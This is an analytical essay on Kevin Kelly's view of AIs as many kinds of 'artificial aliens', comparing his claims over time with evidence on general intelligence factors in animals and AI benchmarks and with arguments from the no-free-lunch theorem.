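# Kevin Kelly's view of AI as many kinds of alien minds

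## What Kelly claims and how the claim has changed

Kevin Kelly is an American writer on technology. From 1984 to 1990 he published and edited the *Whole Earth Review*, a journal of unorthodox technical news. He helped launch the magazine *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until January 1999, according to his biographical note at Edge, a website of essays by scientists and writers. His title at *Wired* is still "senior maverick", and he publishes much of his thinking about AI on his blog, The Technium.

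Kelly places AIs in a space of possible minds, which contains every way to build a mind and has one dimension for each mental ability or trait. A mind's position in the space represents its cognitive profile, the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses. Humans occupy a small region, probably at the edge. For almost two decades Kelly has argued that people are wrong to picture a ladder instead, with insects near the bottom, apes higher up, humans above them, and AIs about to climb past everyone. He calls AIs "artificial aliens" to stress that they think differently from humans and not merely faster or better.

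Four terms come up throughout the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans in nearly all the mental abilities that matter. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AIs designing better AIs. A large language model (LLM) is an AI trained on vast amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Kelly argues against a scenario that combines the first three, in which somebody builds AGI, the AGI designs its own successor, and a superintelligence follows soon after.

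### Five claims in one phrase

"Artificial aliens" is a good phrase partly because it packs so much in. Unpacked, it comes to this:

- AIs think unlike humans.
- AIs differ from one another.
- No single scale ranks minds from less to more intelligent.
- No AI will be good at everything.
- The main value of AIs lies in how differently they think.

Kelly usually asserts these claims together, but some could be true without the others. If every company ran copies of the same very strange model, AIs would be alien and all alike. Chess programs differ a good deal in design, but a rating list can still put them in order. Even without a single scale, one mind could come first on every scale there is, just as an athlete could in principle win all ten events of a decathlon. So Kelly needs a separate argument for the claim that no AI will be good at everything. His argument, taken from engineering,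 is that a gain in one respect requires a loss in another. The claim that alien minds are valuable is also separate, since someone could agree that AIs are alien and think it the worst thing about them.

### From greater minds to different minds

Kelly's first text on the subject is *A Taxonomy of Minds*, a post on The Technium that dates from February 2007, going by the archive address in the reference list of *Taxonomies of Intelligence*. Kelly asked what a mind superior to ours would be like and sketched 29 possibilities, which he admitted were in no order and might contradict each other. One is a human mind running very fast, and another can rewrite its own source code. A third is so slow and spread out that nobody notices it. A "guardian angel" mind enhances one person's mind and is useless to anyone else, and the last on the list communicates faster than light. Several entries separate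 traits that occur together in humans, such as general intelligence and self-awareness, each of which appears without the other.

The post already describes the engineering trade-off. Besides the specialised minds, Kelly expected many "general intelligences", some of them superior to the human mind in many ways, a claim he would later deny. He also wrote about "greater" minds and levels of intelligence, terms that rank minds on a single scale.

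The idea of a space of possible minds predates Kelly. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces it to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who hoped researchers would compare systems in detail instead of sorting them into minds and non-minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers warning that AI could destroy humanity, wrote a post on the design space of minds in June 2008. It is the first post listed on *Mind Space*, a topic page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Kelly and the people he argues with all believe that minds could differ enormously, but that belief doesn't settle whether to worry about them.

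Kelly followed the taxonomy with *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, probably in 2008, though his site shows no date for it. The post is about bootstrapping, or whether a mind can make a mind greater than itself. Kelly separated minds that can only imagine a greater mind from minds that can design one. He placed a third kind beyond these, a mind that makes a greater mind, which then makes a still greater one, and so on. Others call this an intelligence explosion. He didn't know whether humans could manage even the first step.

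Kelly began with a ladder whose rungs are unevenly spaced, so that a series of minds might jump up four levels and stall before the fifth. He replaced it with a rugged landscape, an image from evolutionary biology, because he does not think intelligence grows along one line. Each hill stands for a type of intelligence, and height on a hill for how well a mind suits that type. A mind that improves by small steps climbs the hill it is on and stops at the summit, where every step leads down, even if there is a taller hill across the valley. More power of the same kind would not get it across, though a less perfect but more nimble mind might make the crossing.

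Kelly added one more route, which came out of conversations with the writer George Dyson. A mind too limited to design a greater mind might still build a platform on which one emerges. The two men thought this was happening with the web and Google.

The landscape is a more careful idea than most of what came after it, because Kelly left open whether the terrain is smooth or so rough that self-improving minds get stuck. He said he had no idea whether the levels of intelligence have a limit. He did guess that there would be "millions and billions" of types of mind, disagreeing with the view he attributed to Stephen Wolfram that there is one type of computation and so one sort of universal intelligence.

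Kelly had not settled on one view of AI in those years. In December 2008 Battelle Media quoted him saying that human minds might be followed by a "biosphere of minds", a rainforest of many types. A few weeks later he answered Edge's annual question about what would change everything. In the passage quoted in MindBlog's *A new kind of mind* (2009), he expects an AI that would live on the web and grow smarter with every click, at a self-accelerating rate. That describes a single growing mind, and it looks a lot like the runaway process he would later call a myth.

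Kelly (2015) introduced the phrase itself in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, another Edge piece, which answered a question about machines that think. He now emphasized different minds more than greater ones. He wrote that new kinds of thinking need not be faster or deeper than ours, and that some will be simpler. For example, engineers build machines that are good at statistics because people are bad at it, and a driving AI is better for not driving like a person, since people get distracted. Bigger rewards would come from minds that can think what humans cannot think at all. He suggested that understanding quantum gravity and dark matter might require such minds, perhaps hundreds of species of them working together, and that people might have to build intermediate minds to help design the stranger ones. His earlier version of this bootstrapping led to greater minds rather than more alien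 ones.

Kelly took a firmer position in his book *The Inevitable* (2016). In the excerpt that TED ran as *Why we need to create AI that thinks*, he wrote that "all cognition is specialized". He expected the intelligence steering a truck to be a different species from the one assessing mortgages. As an example of an un-human ability, he described uploading 130,000 of his own photographs to Google, whose software could instantly show him every one with a bicycle or his mother in it. He thought AI's alienness would eventually matter more than its speed or power.

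Around the time the book was published, Kelly gave a TEDSummit talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*. He told the audience that technologies tend in certain directions, much as gravity pulls raindrops down into a valley, although nobody can predict the path of a single drop. In the book, he applies the same idea to AI, arguing that people will certainly put intelligence into everything they make but that its character is still open. He gives this as his reason for listing kinds of minds.

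### The 2017 essay

Kelly's fullest statement appeared in *Wired* on 25 April 2017 as *The AI Cargo Cult*, and on his blog as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He was answering a fear he heard after every talk he gave: that AIs will become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and resources, and humans go extinct. He named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates among those who took it seriously. The scenario rests on five assumptions, he argued, none with evidence behind it, and he set five "heresies" against them:

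1. Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.
2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't have them either.
3. Cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another material.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one of the things that progress depends on.

Kelly's idea of AIs as artificial aliens depends on his claims that intelligence has many dimensions and that no mind is general-purpose. If both claims are wrong, minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and AIs may move up it.

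Kelly's other three arguments support the claim less. His argument about materials starts from the result in the theory of computation that any universal computer can imitate any other, given unlimited memory and time. Real machines have neither, so he concludes that what a mind runs on shapes how it can think, and that complex minds on silicon will be unlike human ones. This supports at least the claim that AI minds will be alien. His argument about limits is weak. He reasons that intelligence should have limits because temperature and speed do, and he asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum. But the limit could just as well be far above us. His argument about progress is directed against "thinkism", his name for the belief that more thinking is all that fast progress needs, and it doesn't depend on whether intelligence forms a ladder.

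The essay's best-known image is the aircraft. Inventors who wanted to fly studied birds, which flap their wings, but a propeller bolted to a wide, fixed wing worked instead. Kelly calls this "alien flying" because biology never produced it. He similarly expects engineers to take hints from brains and end up with modes of thinking that exist nowhere in nature.

The comparison with flight works well for the claims that AIs will think unlike us and that this makes them useful. It doesn't support the claim about scales, because an airliner flies faster than any bird and carries far more, and both of those comparisons are meaningful. It may give some support to the trade-off, since an airliner can't land on a branch, though that limitation rarely matters to people who own airliners.

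The essay also contains a list of 26 minds, trimmed from the older taxonomy, that is hard to reconcile with the surrounding argument. One entry is a general problem-solving mind without self-awareness, yet a few pages later Kelly predicts hundreds of new species of thinking, "none that will be general purpose". Another is a mind that creates a greater mind that creates a yet greater one, which raises the question of what "greater" measures if "smarter than humans" means nothing. Kelly has an answer, since he introduces the list as minds superior to us "in some way". But this implies that "smarter" has a meaning once someone specifies "at what", which is a more modest claim than his headline.

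Kelly proposed a Cambrian explosion instead of an intelligence explosion, with intelligence diversifying into many new varieties as animals did half a billion years ago. He closed by granting that he could be wrong and that somebody might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence.

### What stayed and what moved

Kelly's central picture has barely changed. In a November 2025 interview on the podcast TWiT's *Intelligent Machines*, he insisted on speaking of AIs in the plural. He pointed out that nobody talks about "the machine" in their life, since a jet and a flashlight have so little in common. He said AIs would be "other" rather than above or below us, and compared them to Spock in *Star Trek*, who makes jokes of a sort. In another 2025 interview, Every's *How to Predict the Future Like Kevin Kelly*, he called humans "an edge species".

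Kelly has since added an analogy from chemistry. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025) and in the podcast interview, he treats intelligence as a compound. Different minds would combine ingredients such as reasoning, memory and spatial sense in different proportions. He acknowledges that nobody has a list of the ingredients yet. Still, the analogy improves on his comparisons to symphonies and rainforests, because researchers could test it by trying to find such a list.

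Kelly continues to hold this view in his 2026 posts. *A Catechism for Robots*, a draft dated 13 April, is a set of questions and answers for future robots with bodies and memories. In it he writes "There is no ladder of being" and then describes a landscape on which each point of existence deserves its own kind of dignity. Because he is discussing how to treat robots, his rejection of the ladder is now a moral idea as much as a claim about measurement. In the same answer he ties respect to a being's degree of agency, self-awareness and capacity for suffering, which is hard to distinguish from ranking beings. In *Quiet, My Exoself* he expects people to build hundreds, maybe thousands, of new types of mind in the coming decade, each for some newly invented task.

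Kelly's view has changed most on general intelligence. He expected many general minds in 2007 and none in 2017. In 2026, he describes the leading models as "by default, generalists" in *Most Improbable Agent of You*, and his sketch of AI fifty years from now includes general-purpose AIs running the back offices of corporations. In *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*, he treats the possibility of AGI as an open question that may still be open in 2029. By August 2026 he was also listing whether intelligence has one dimension or many among the things nobody knows. He makes these remarks in passing, but the main claims of his 2017 essay were answers to these two questions.

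LLMs probably explain a good part of this. Kelly told TWiT that they had shocked everybody because software for translating language began to show glimmers of reasoning, which kept improving as developers made the models bigger. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, he argues that human writing contains human thinking, so a system that distils the patterns of the writing also picks up some patterns of the thinking. If he is right, today's best AIs are less alien than the name suggests. Kelly can reply that no person could memorise the internet, and that a model may reach a human answer in an unhuman way. Both could be true. But in 2017 he held that very human-like thought would need very human-like wet tissue, and by his own later account, models running on silicon have acquired a fair amount of human-like thinking from text.

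Kelly sees difference from human minds as the chief asset of most AIs, but he now also makes an exception for intimacy. He uses "exoself" for an always-on AI that knows its owner better than the owner does. He doubts that people will accept an alien mind in this role, because it would feel "less like intimacy and more like possession".

Kelly most recently extended the claim to consciousness, in *Conscious or Not* (15 June 2026), though the 2007 list had already separated self-awareness from intelligence. He suspects that consciousness, like intelligence in his view, will turn out to have many types and degrees, mixed differently in each creature or machine. Gorillas would have some types and dogs others, the immune system would have dim bits of consciousness, and LLMs would have primitive degrees of it. Engineers could then build clever minds with hardly any consciousness, which is what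 Kelly would want in a self-driving car.

Kelly was replying to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued in *The Atlantic* that today's LLMs are not conscious. Chiang cited a point by the neuroscientist Anil Seth: nobody thinks AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, is conscious, although its architecture resembles that of an LLM. On this view, people are swayed by an LLM's grammatical sentences. Kelly answers that AlphaFold does have a sliver of consciousness, a "molecular" kind, and that language matters because human self-awareness depends on it. He gives an argument for the claim about language but none for the sliver, and he concedes in the same post that nobody knows how to detect or measure consciousness. For intelligence, he could point to tasks on which a calculator, a search engine and a person score differently. He has no such tasks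 for consciousness, so his case for many kinds of it rests on the analogy with intelligence.

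## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

Kelly's argument against the ladder also starts from minds that score differently on different tasks. He makes it most fully in the 2017 essay on The Technium, in four steps:

1. A mind is a bundle of separate abilities, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory.
2. The bundles differ between species. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, and it is dim at much else.
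3. No common measure exists for comparing one whole bundle with another.
4. So "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

Kelly argues that if intelligence had one dimension, zoologists should be able to rank eight very different animals by it, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale. He knows of no scientific evidence for such a ranking. The New Atlantis agreed with him, comparing three animals. Dogs read human gestures and tones of voice in ways that chimpanzees can't, but they are far worse than crows at using tools, so it makes little sense to ask which of the three is the most intelligent.

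Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the ladder of evolution, on which fish rise into reptiles, reptiles into mammals and mammals into humans, each more evolved than the last. Biologists have discarded that picture. Kelly prefers a disk-shaped diagram that David Hillis of the University of Texas drew from DNA evidence, with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim. Humans are on the rim with cockroaches, clams and bacteria, since all of them descend from equally long lines of survivors. This is a fair correction, but it concerns ancestry, and equally evolved species can still be ranked on a particular trait, as a cheetah and a tortoise can be on speed.

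### Outclassed without a ranking

The first three steps are plausible. The trouble is the fourth, as a small example shows. Here are four minds with invented scores out of ten:

| Mind | Arithmetic | Remembering places | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Squirrel | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Calculator | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Imagined AI | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Nobody can rank the human, the squirrel and the calculator without deciding how much each ability counts. If all three abilities count equally, the human beats the other two. If remembering places counts ten times as much as each other ability, the squirrel comes first overall, with 91 points to the AI's 79. But the AI is better than the human at every ability, so no choice of weights puts the human above it. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something, so the AI dominates the human. "Smarter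 than humans" can therefore have a clear meaning even if "smarter" can't rank every pair of minds.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same reply to Kelly using baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, and so is plainly a better centre fielder. The post adds that even if all five of Kelly's heresies are true, superintelligence could still exist, since it only has to outperform people. If machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will pass humans on one dimension after another rather than on a single date.

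A reader objected in a comment on the post that everyone knows the component skills of baseball, but there is no agreed list for intelligence. This is a real difficulty because dominance depends on the list. If the table had a fourth column for comforting a crying child, and the human scored higher on it, the AI would no longer dominate. Anyone determined to keep humans unbeaten could keep adding columns, but eventually the added abilities would not be ones that people had in mind when they worried about smarter machines.

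Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave two replies to Kelly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The first is that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. The second doesn't require the machine to be better at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, so on Kelly's reasoning it is meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell thinks this would be little comfort to the chimpanzees. The second reply is better because it fits how people use the word "smarter". They still call humans smarter than chimpanzees, even if chimpanzees have better short-term memory, because humans are far ahead in most other abilities.

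Kelly partly accepts that an entity better than humans at everything would count as more intelligent. In the same essay, he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single industrial machine beats an average person at everything. This prediction is meaningful and could turn out to be false.

### The odds of a clean sweep

Dominance is rare in a case that favors Kelly, where each mind has *d* independent abilities, so that one score doesn't help predict another. If two minds are drawn at random from the same pool and ties are ignored, the first has a one-half chance of scoring higher on each ability. It therefore dominates the second, by scoring higher on all of them, with probability 1/2^*d*, which is 1/8 for three abilities and 1/1024 for ten. Since either mind could dominate, the chance that one dominates the other is twice as high, or 1/512 for ten abilities.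 Almost all pairs of minds would then be unrankable, and Kelly would be right in practice.

An AI need not be drawn from the same population as humans. Suppose it has a 95% chance of beating a given person on each of 20 independent abilities. It wins on all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). To have a 95% chance of winning on all 20, it would need about a 99.7% chance on each. But a superintelligence only has to be far better at *nearly* all the abilities that matter, and the AI in this example wins on at least 18 of the 20 about 92% of the time. A person's lead on the other two would be a weak reason to call the comparison meaningless.

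One mind is more likely to dominate another if abilities tend to rise together. The correlation between two abilities is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. If two minds come from the same pool, scores follow bell curves, and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the first mind dominates the second is 1/(*d* + 1) for *d* abilities. For ten abilities that is 1/11, more than ninety times the figure for independent abilities. At a correlation of 0.8 it is about 23%. At a correlation of 1, each mind has a one-half chance of dominating the other, so one of them always does and minds can be ranked on a single scale.

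The New Atlantis conceded in a postscript that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others, and didn't think this hurt Kelly's argument. But it weakens his argument a good deal, because whether minds can be ranked on one scale depends mostly on how strong that tendency is, which researchers can measure.

### General factors in animals

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Researchers use such correlations to calculate a general factor, a single statistical quantity that typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in human scores across many different tests.

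Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik's *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) reviewed the search for a general factor of intelligence in animals. Experimenters have tested mice on groups of tasks such as finding a route through a maze, telling odours apart and learning to avoid a shock. A general factor usually explains 30 to 40% of the differences between individual mice. Flaim and Blaisdell's *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) extended the search to pigeons. Results for apes are less consistent. One team found no general factor in 106 chimpanzees, or in 105 two-year-old children who took the same tests, but another team found one in 99 chimpanzees using a shortened version.

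Kelly's challenge is about different species, though, and for primates, at least, there is evidence of something like the line he said nobody had found. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis that combined nine kinds of laboratory test across 24 groups of primates. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings between them, and great apes outperformed all the others. A second analysis used reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and foraging for hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor explained 65% of the variation.

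A study that compared 99 individuals from seven primate species on 17 tasks found no general factor of intelligence. Burkart and colleagues suspect that individual scores were too noisy, and some of the species too closely matched, to reveal one. They also warn that a more varied sample produces a bigger factor, so the large figures for primates partly reflect the inclusion of both lemur-like species and gorillas. Kelly's squirrel example still holds, because food-storing animals do have specialised memories for places, which typically don't help them with other problems. Burkart and colleagues conclude that animal minds mix general and specialised abilities, which doesn't fully support either Kelly's claim or a single scale of intelligence. The evidence also doesn't provide a way to rank species as different as an octopus and a parrot.

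### General factors in AI

AI researchers have an easier job, because they can give the same standard tests, or benchmarks, to hundreds of models. The research group Epoch AI calculated the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, known as the first principal component. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), this component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer and bad at vision and hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models filled the top five places, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title.

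Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page compares benchmarks two at a time and reports a typical correlation of 0.73. The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding.

The latest figures are higher. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the 96 entries on a public leaderboard in July 2026 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. Some entries were the same model at different effort settings. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component captured 79% of the variation. Even the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools didn't form a separate group.

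Some of this correlation arises because models improve over time. Models from 2025 beat models from 2019 at almost everything, so a sample that contains both will show strong correlations between nearly any two tests. Two researchers corrected for this by measuring how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date, and both found that the main factor shrank but remained large. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) studied 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component fell from 90% of the variation to 77%. In Zhu's data, the main factor fell from 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common to about 60%.

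Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as companies specialise. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months, but each group contained only seven models. He also reports that most of the remaining correlations were negative once he removed the general factor, as if strength in one area came at the expense of another. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing a factor that weights five benchmarks almost equally leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model. Their average correlation therefore has to be near −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

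Zhu has better evidence that one number isn't enough. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores somewhat better than one, but not when he used a different family of prediction methods. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 openly available models. The structure that predicted with the least error had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure is probably the fairest short description of the evidence so far, and it resembles what Burkart and colleagues concluded about animals.

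### One factor, many possible causes

These statistics can't prove that AIs have a single faculty of intelligence, which some models have more of. Rich, populous countries tend to win more Olympic medals than small, poor ones in swimming, rowing and gymnastics, so a statistician would find a general factor of national sporting ability. But that factor would consist largely of population and wealth.

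Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in AI models' benchmark scores largely reflects model size. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests dropped from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variation in scores to size. Scores may also correlate because models learn from much the same internet text and their makers work towards the same well-known benchmarks.

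Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly identical benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves a model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which all improve because customers want them all and developers pay for each one. The author leans slightly towards the contingent world because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

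Animal researchers have had the same argument. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) replied to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait".

If a newer AI model is better at everything, it will dominate the older one whether its developers improved one underlying ability or forty separate ones. The difference matters a great deal for abilities that nobody tests or trains. Those should also improve in the deep world, where one underlying ability raises the rest, but they may not in the contingent world, where developers have to improve each ability separately. That would leave gaps where humans stay ahead.

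These samples also consist entirely of AI models, so they can't place humans on the scale. A general factor can also miss abilities that everything in the sample lacks. Cars have become faster, safer and more comfortable together over a century, so an analyst would find a strong general factor of car quality, but it wouldn't reflect the fact that cars can't climb stairs.

### Strange intelligence

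The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a view like Kelly's in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are vast numbers of both, and no principled way to sort them into types or decide how much each type counts. They write that anyone can build a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but someone else can build an equally plausible formula that gives a very different answer.

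Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence with a distinction between familiar intelligence, which works like ours, and strange intelligence, which combines superhuman performance with failures few people would make. On this view, a program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as humans do with optical illusions, and the mistake alone doesn't prove that the program lacks general ability. By the same logic, a high score on an IQ test or benchmark doesn't prove that an AI has the wider abilities that tend to go with such a score in people.

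Ranking a squirrel against a calculator depends on how we weight their abilities, because each is better at something. The weights stop mattering as one mind becomes better at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel nearly concede this when they write that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A comparison isn't arbitrary if almost every plausible measure gives the same result.

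They also say that ranking intelligence on one scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Their evidence for weak correlations comes from research on animals and from the psychologist Howard Gardner's work on humans. The primate studies and the AI benchmarks mostly suggest that abilities are more strongly correlated. They give a separate argument for doubting that AIs will outperform people at virtually everything, which is that minds with different designs will keep different strengths.

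Kelly and the two philosophers have a strong case when it comes to the size of differences in intelligence. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as going from 115 to 130. Indexes of AI capability have the same flaw, because the spacing of their scores depends on modelling assumptions. So a claim that AIs are twice as smart as last year, or getting smarter exponentially, has no clear meaning without much more explanation. Saying that one AI is smarter than another requires only a ranking. Geologists, for example, rank minerals by which one scratches which, without needing to know how much harder diamond is than quartz.

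In *Without a theory of intelligence* (The Technium, August 2026), Kelly compares AI researchers to the engineers who spent decades building inefficient steam engines because they had no theory of heat. He hopes that building and dissecting thousands of artificial minds will produce a theory of intelligence, perhaps one that sets limits on "how smart anything can get", though he allows that there may be no such theory to find. The comparison with heat is awkward for his 2017 essay, since people had thermometers and could tell which of two days was hotter long before they understood what heat was. Kelly now admits that nobody knows what intelligence is or how to quantify it. He also writes "We don't know that either" about the number of dimensions, which his first heresy had treated as settled.

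## Whether AIs will be specialised and unlike one another

Kelly also has an engineering reason for thinking that no AI will beat people at everything. "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs," he writes in the 2017 essay on The Technium. He allows that someone could build a mind like a Swiss-army knife, which does many things adequately and none very well. But a specialist would beat it at each job, so he expects people to build many kinds of specialised minds. His list in the same essay includes a general problem-solving mind, so he presumably thinks such a mind is possible but uncompetitive.

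The maxim holds when the generalist and the specialist have equal resources. Suppose that skill at a task depends only on how much computing power a developer devotes to it. A developer who spreads 1,000 units evenly over 50 tasks puts 20 into each, and will lose on any one task to a rival who puts all 1,000 into it. But the same developer will beat fifty small firms that each put 10 units into a single one of those tasks. The camera in a smartphone is worse than a professional photographer's, but it is better than the cheap cameras most people used to own, and has largely replaced them.

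Learning one skill can also improve another, in which case a generalist doesn't have to divide its resources so strictly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites an OpenAI finding that a language model got better at language when it was trained together with a vision model.

The trade-off is most convincing for robots. In The Technium's *Robot Basketball* (2026), Kelly describes a bet with Craig Mod, who thinks robots will beat the best human players in a full game by 2040. Kelly thinks engineers can build a machine that shoots, sprints, jumps or dribbles superbly, but will struggle to fit all four skills into one human-sized body. He estimates that a person uses perhaps 400 watts playing basketball, while a robot needs about 2,000 for strenuous movement. A robot has to carry all its motors and batteries all the time, so each new ability adds weight,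 whereas software can load a tool for chess or tax law only when it is needed.

### A theorem about every possible problem

In a 2017 essay that he later republished on The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel looked for a deeper basis for Kelly's argument in the no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, no method of learning or searching does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

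For example, a forecaster sees the weather on three days and has to predict the fourth. If each day is either sunny or rainy, there are 16 possible four-day sequences. For every way the first three days can go, one sequence ends in sun and one in rain. The rules "tomorrow will be like today" and "tomorrow will be the opposite" are therefore each right for exactly eight sequences. If all 16 sequences are equally likely, no rule can do better than a coin toss.

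But weather isn't like that, and in most places "tomorrow will be like today" is the better rule. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the theorem holds for a set of equally likely search problems exactly when shuffling the values in any of the problems always produces another problem in the set. If one problem is to find the lowest point in a landscape, the set must also include every possible rearrangement of that landscape's altitudes, so walking downhill would be no help. They conclude that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

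Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the same point about learning. They measure how simple data are by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Random data can almost never be compressed much, since at most one string of bits in 1,024 can be shortened by 11 bits or more. Real data sets compress a great deal. They also turned tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and fed them to networks designed for vision, which still learned the patterns. They conclude that a single flexible learner with a preference for simple explanations can work in many unrelated fields.

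David Wolpert, who proved the original theorem, points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that a method does well only if it matches the problems it is applied to, and that showing the world has structure doesn't show which method matches it. So the case for general AI needs evidence that today's methods suit a wide range of real problems. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues provide some evidence, and the performance of general models provides more. The theorem doesn't favour specialised AI either, because averaged over all possible problems, a chess program is no better at choosing moves than a program that picks them at random.

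### How far humans are from the limit

Hoel knew that the theorem ignores how likely each problem is, so he relied on a looser "No Free Lunch principle". He argued that no organism could be the fittest in every environment, since it would have to withstand heat better than bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Similarly, no single brain or network will play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination.

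This is probably true if "perfect" is meant literally. But a reader replied to Hoel that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite the theorem. The reader added that there may be a boundary at which every gain requires a loss, but humans could be far from it. Kelly's claim that no AI will do everything better than people depends on humans being close to that boundary in at least some respects.

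*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay written in reply to Kelly and Hoel, lists limits on human brains that don't apply to a data centre. Brains have to run on the energy an animal can get from food, and babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal. Neurons in the cortex are already almost small enough for random misfiring to become a serious problem. Evolution also selected for reproduction and for getting on with a group, which often rewarded being liked over being right. Data centres have other limits, such as their electricity supply, and brains are remarkably efficient, running on about 25 watts. But there is no reason for a machine's limits to stop it at the human level.

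The essay also observes that people's mental abilities tend to rise together, which is hard to explain if strengthening one weakens another. Where two ways of thinking conflict, an AI might be able to switch between them as needed, so it would only have to give one up temporarily.

Hoel has since partly changed his mind. In a note added to the essay, he stands by his principle and still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. But he accepts that individual systems can now do well at many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime.

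### Generalists and specialists in 2026

Kelly predicted hundreds of new species of mind, none of them general-purpose, but the leading AIs of late 2026 are general-purpose. A single family of models, Anthropic's Claude, can do cryptography, write code and choose experiments. An internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and computers have checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). Infobae reported in October, citing a company filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) found that on eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human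 experts on each task.

Specialised models still lead in some fields. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, as AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). This supports Kelly's view that specialised minds will remain useful. It is less reassuring for humans, because a general model can use the hurricane model just as a human forecaster does.

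Kelly assessed the gaps in AI in *Three Modes of Cognition* (March 2026), published on The Technium, which divides human-like intelligence into three parts. He wrote that LLMs already had knowledge reasoning, which comes from reading everything, and that theirs greatly exceeded what humans can do. World sense is a grasp of how physical things behave, such as the fact that objects don't vanish when you stop looking at them. Continuous learning is the ability to improve from day to day, and he thought AIs almost entirely lacked it. An LLM that you corrected would forget the correction by the next conversation, and he gave this as the reason AIs couldn't hold a real job.

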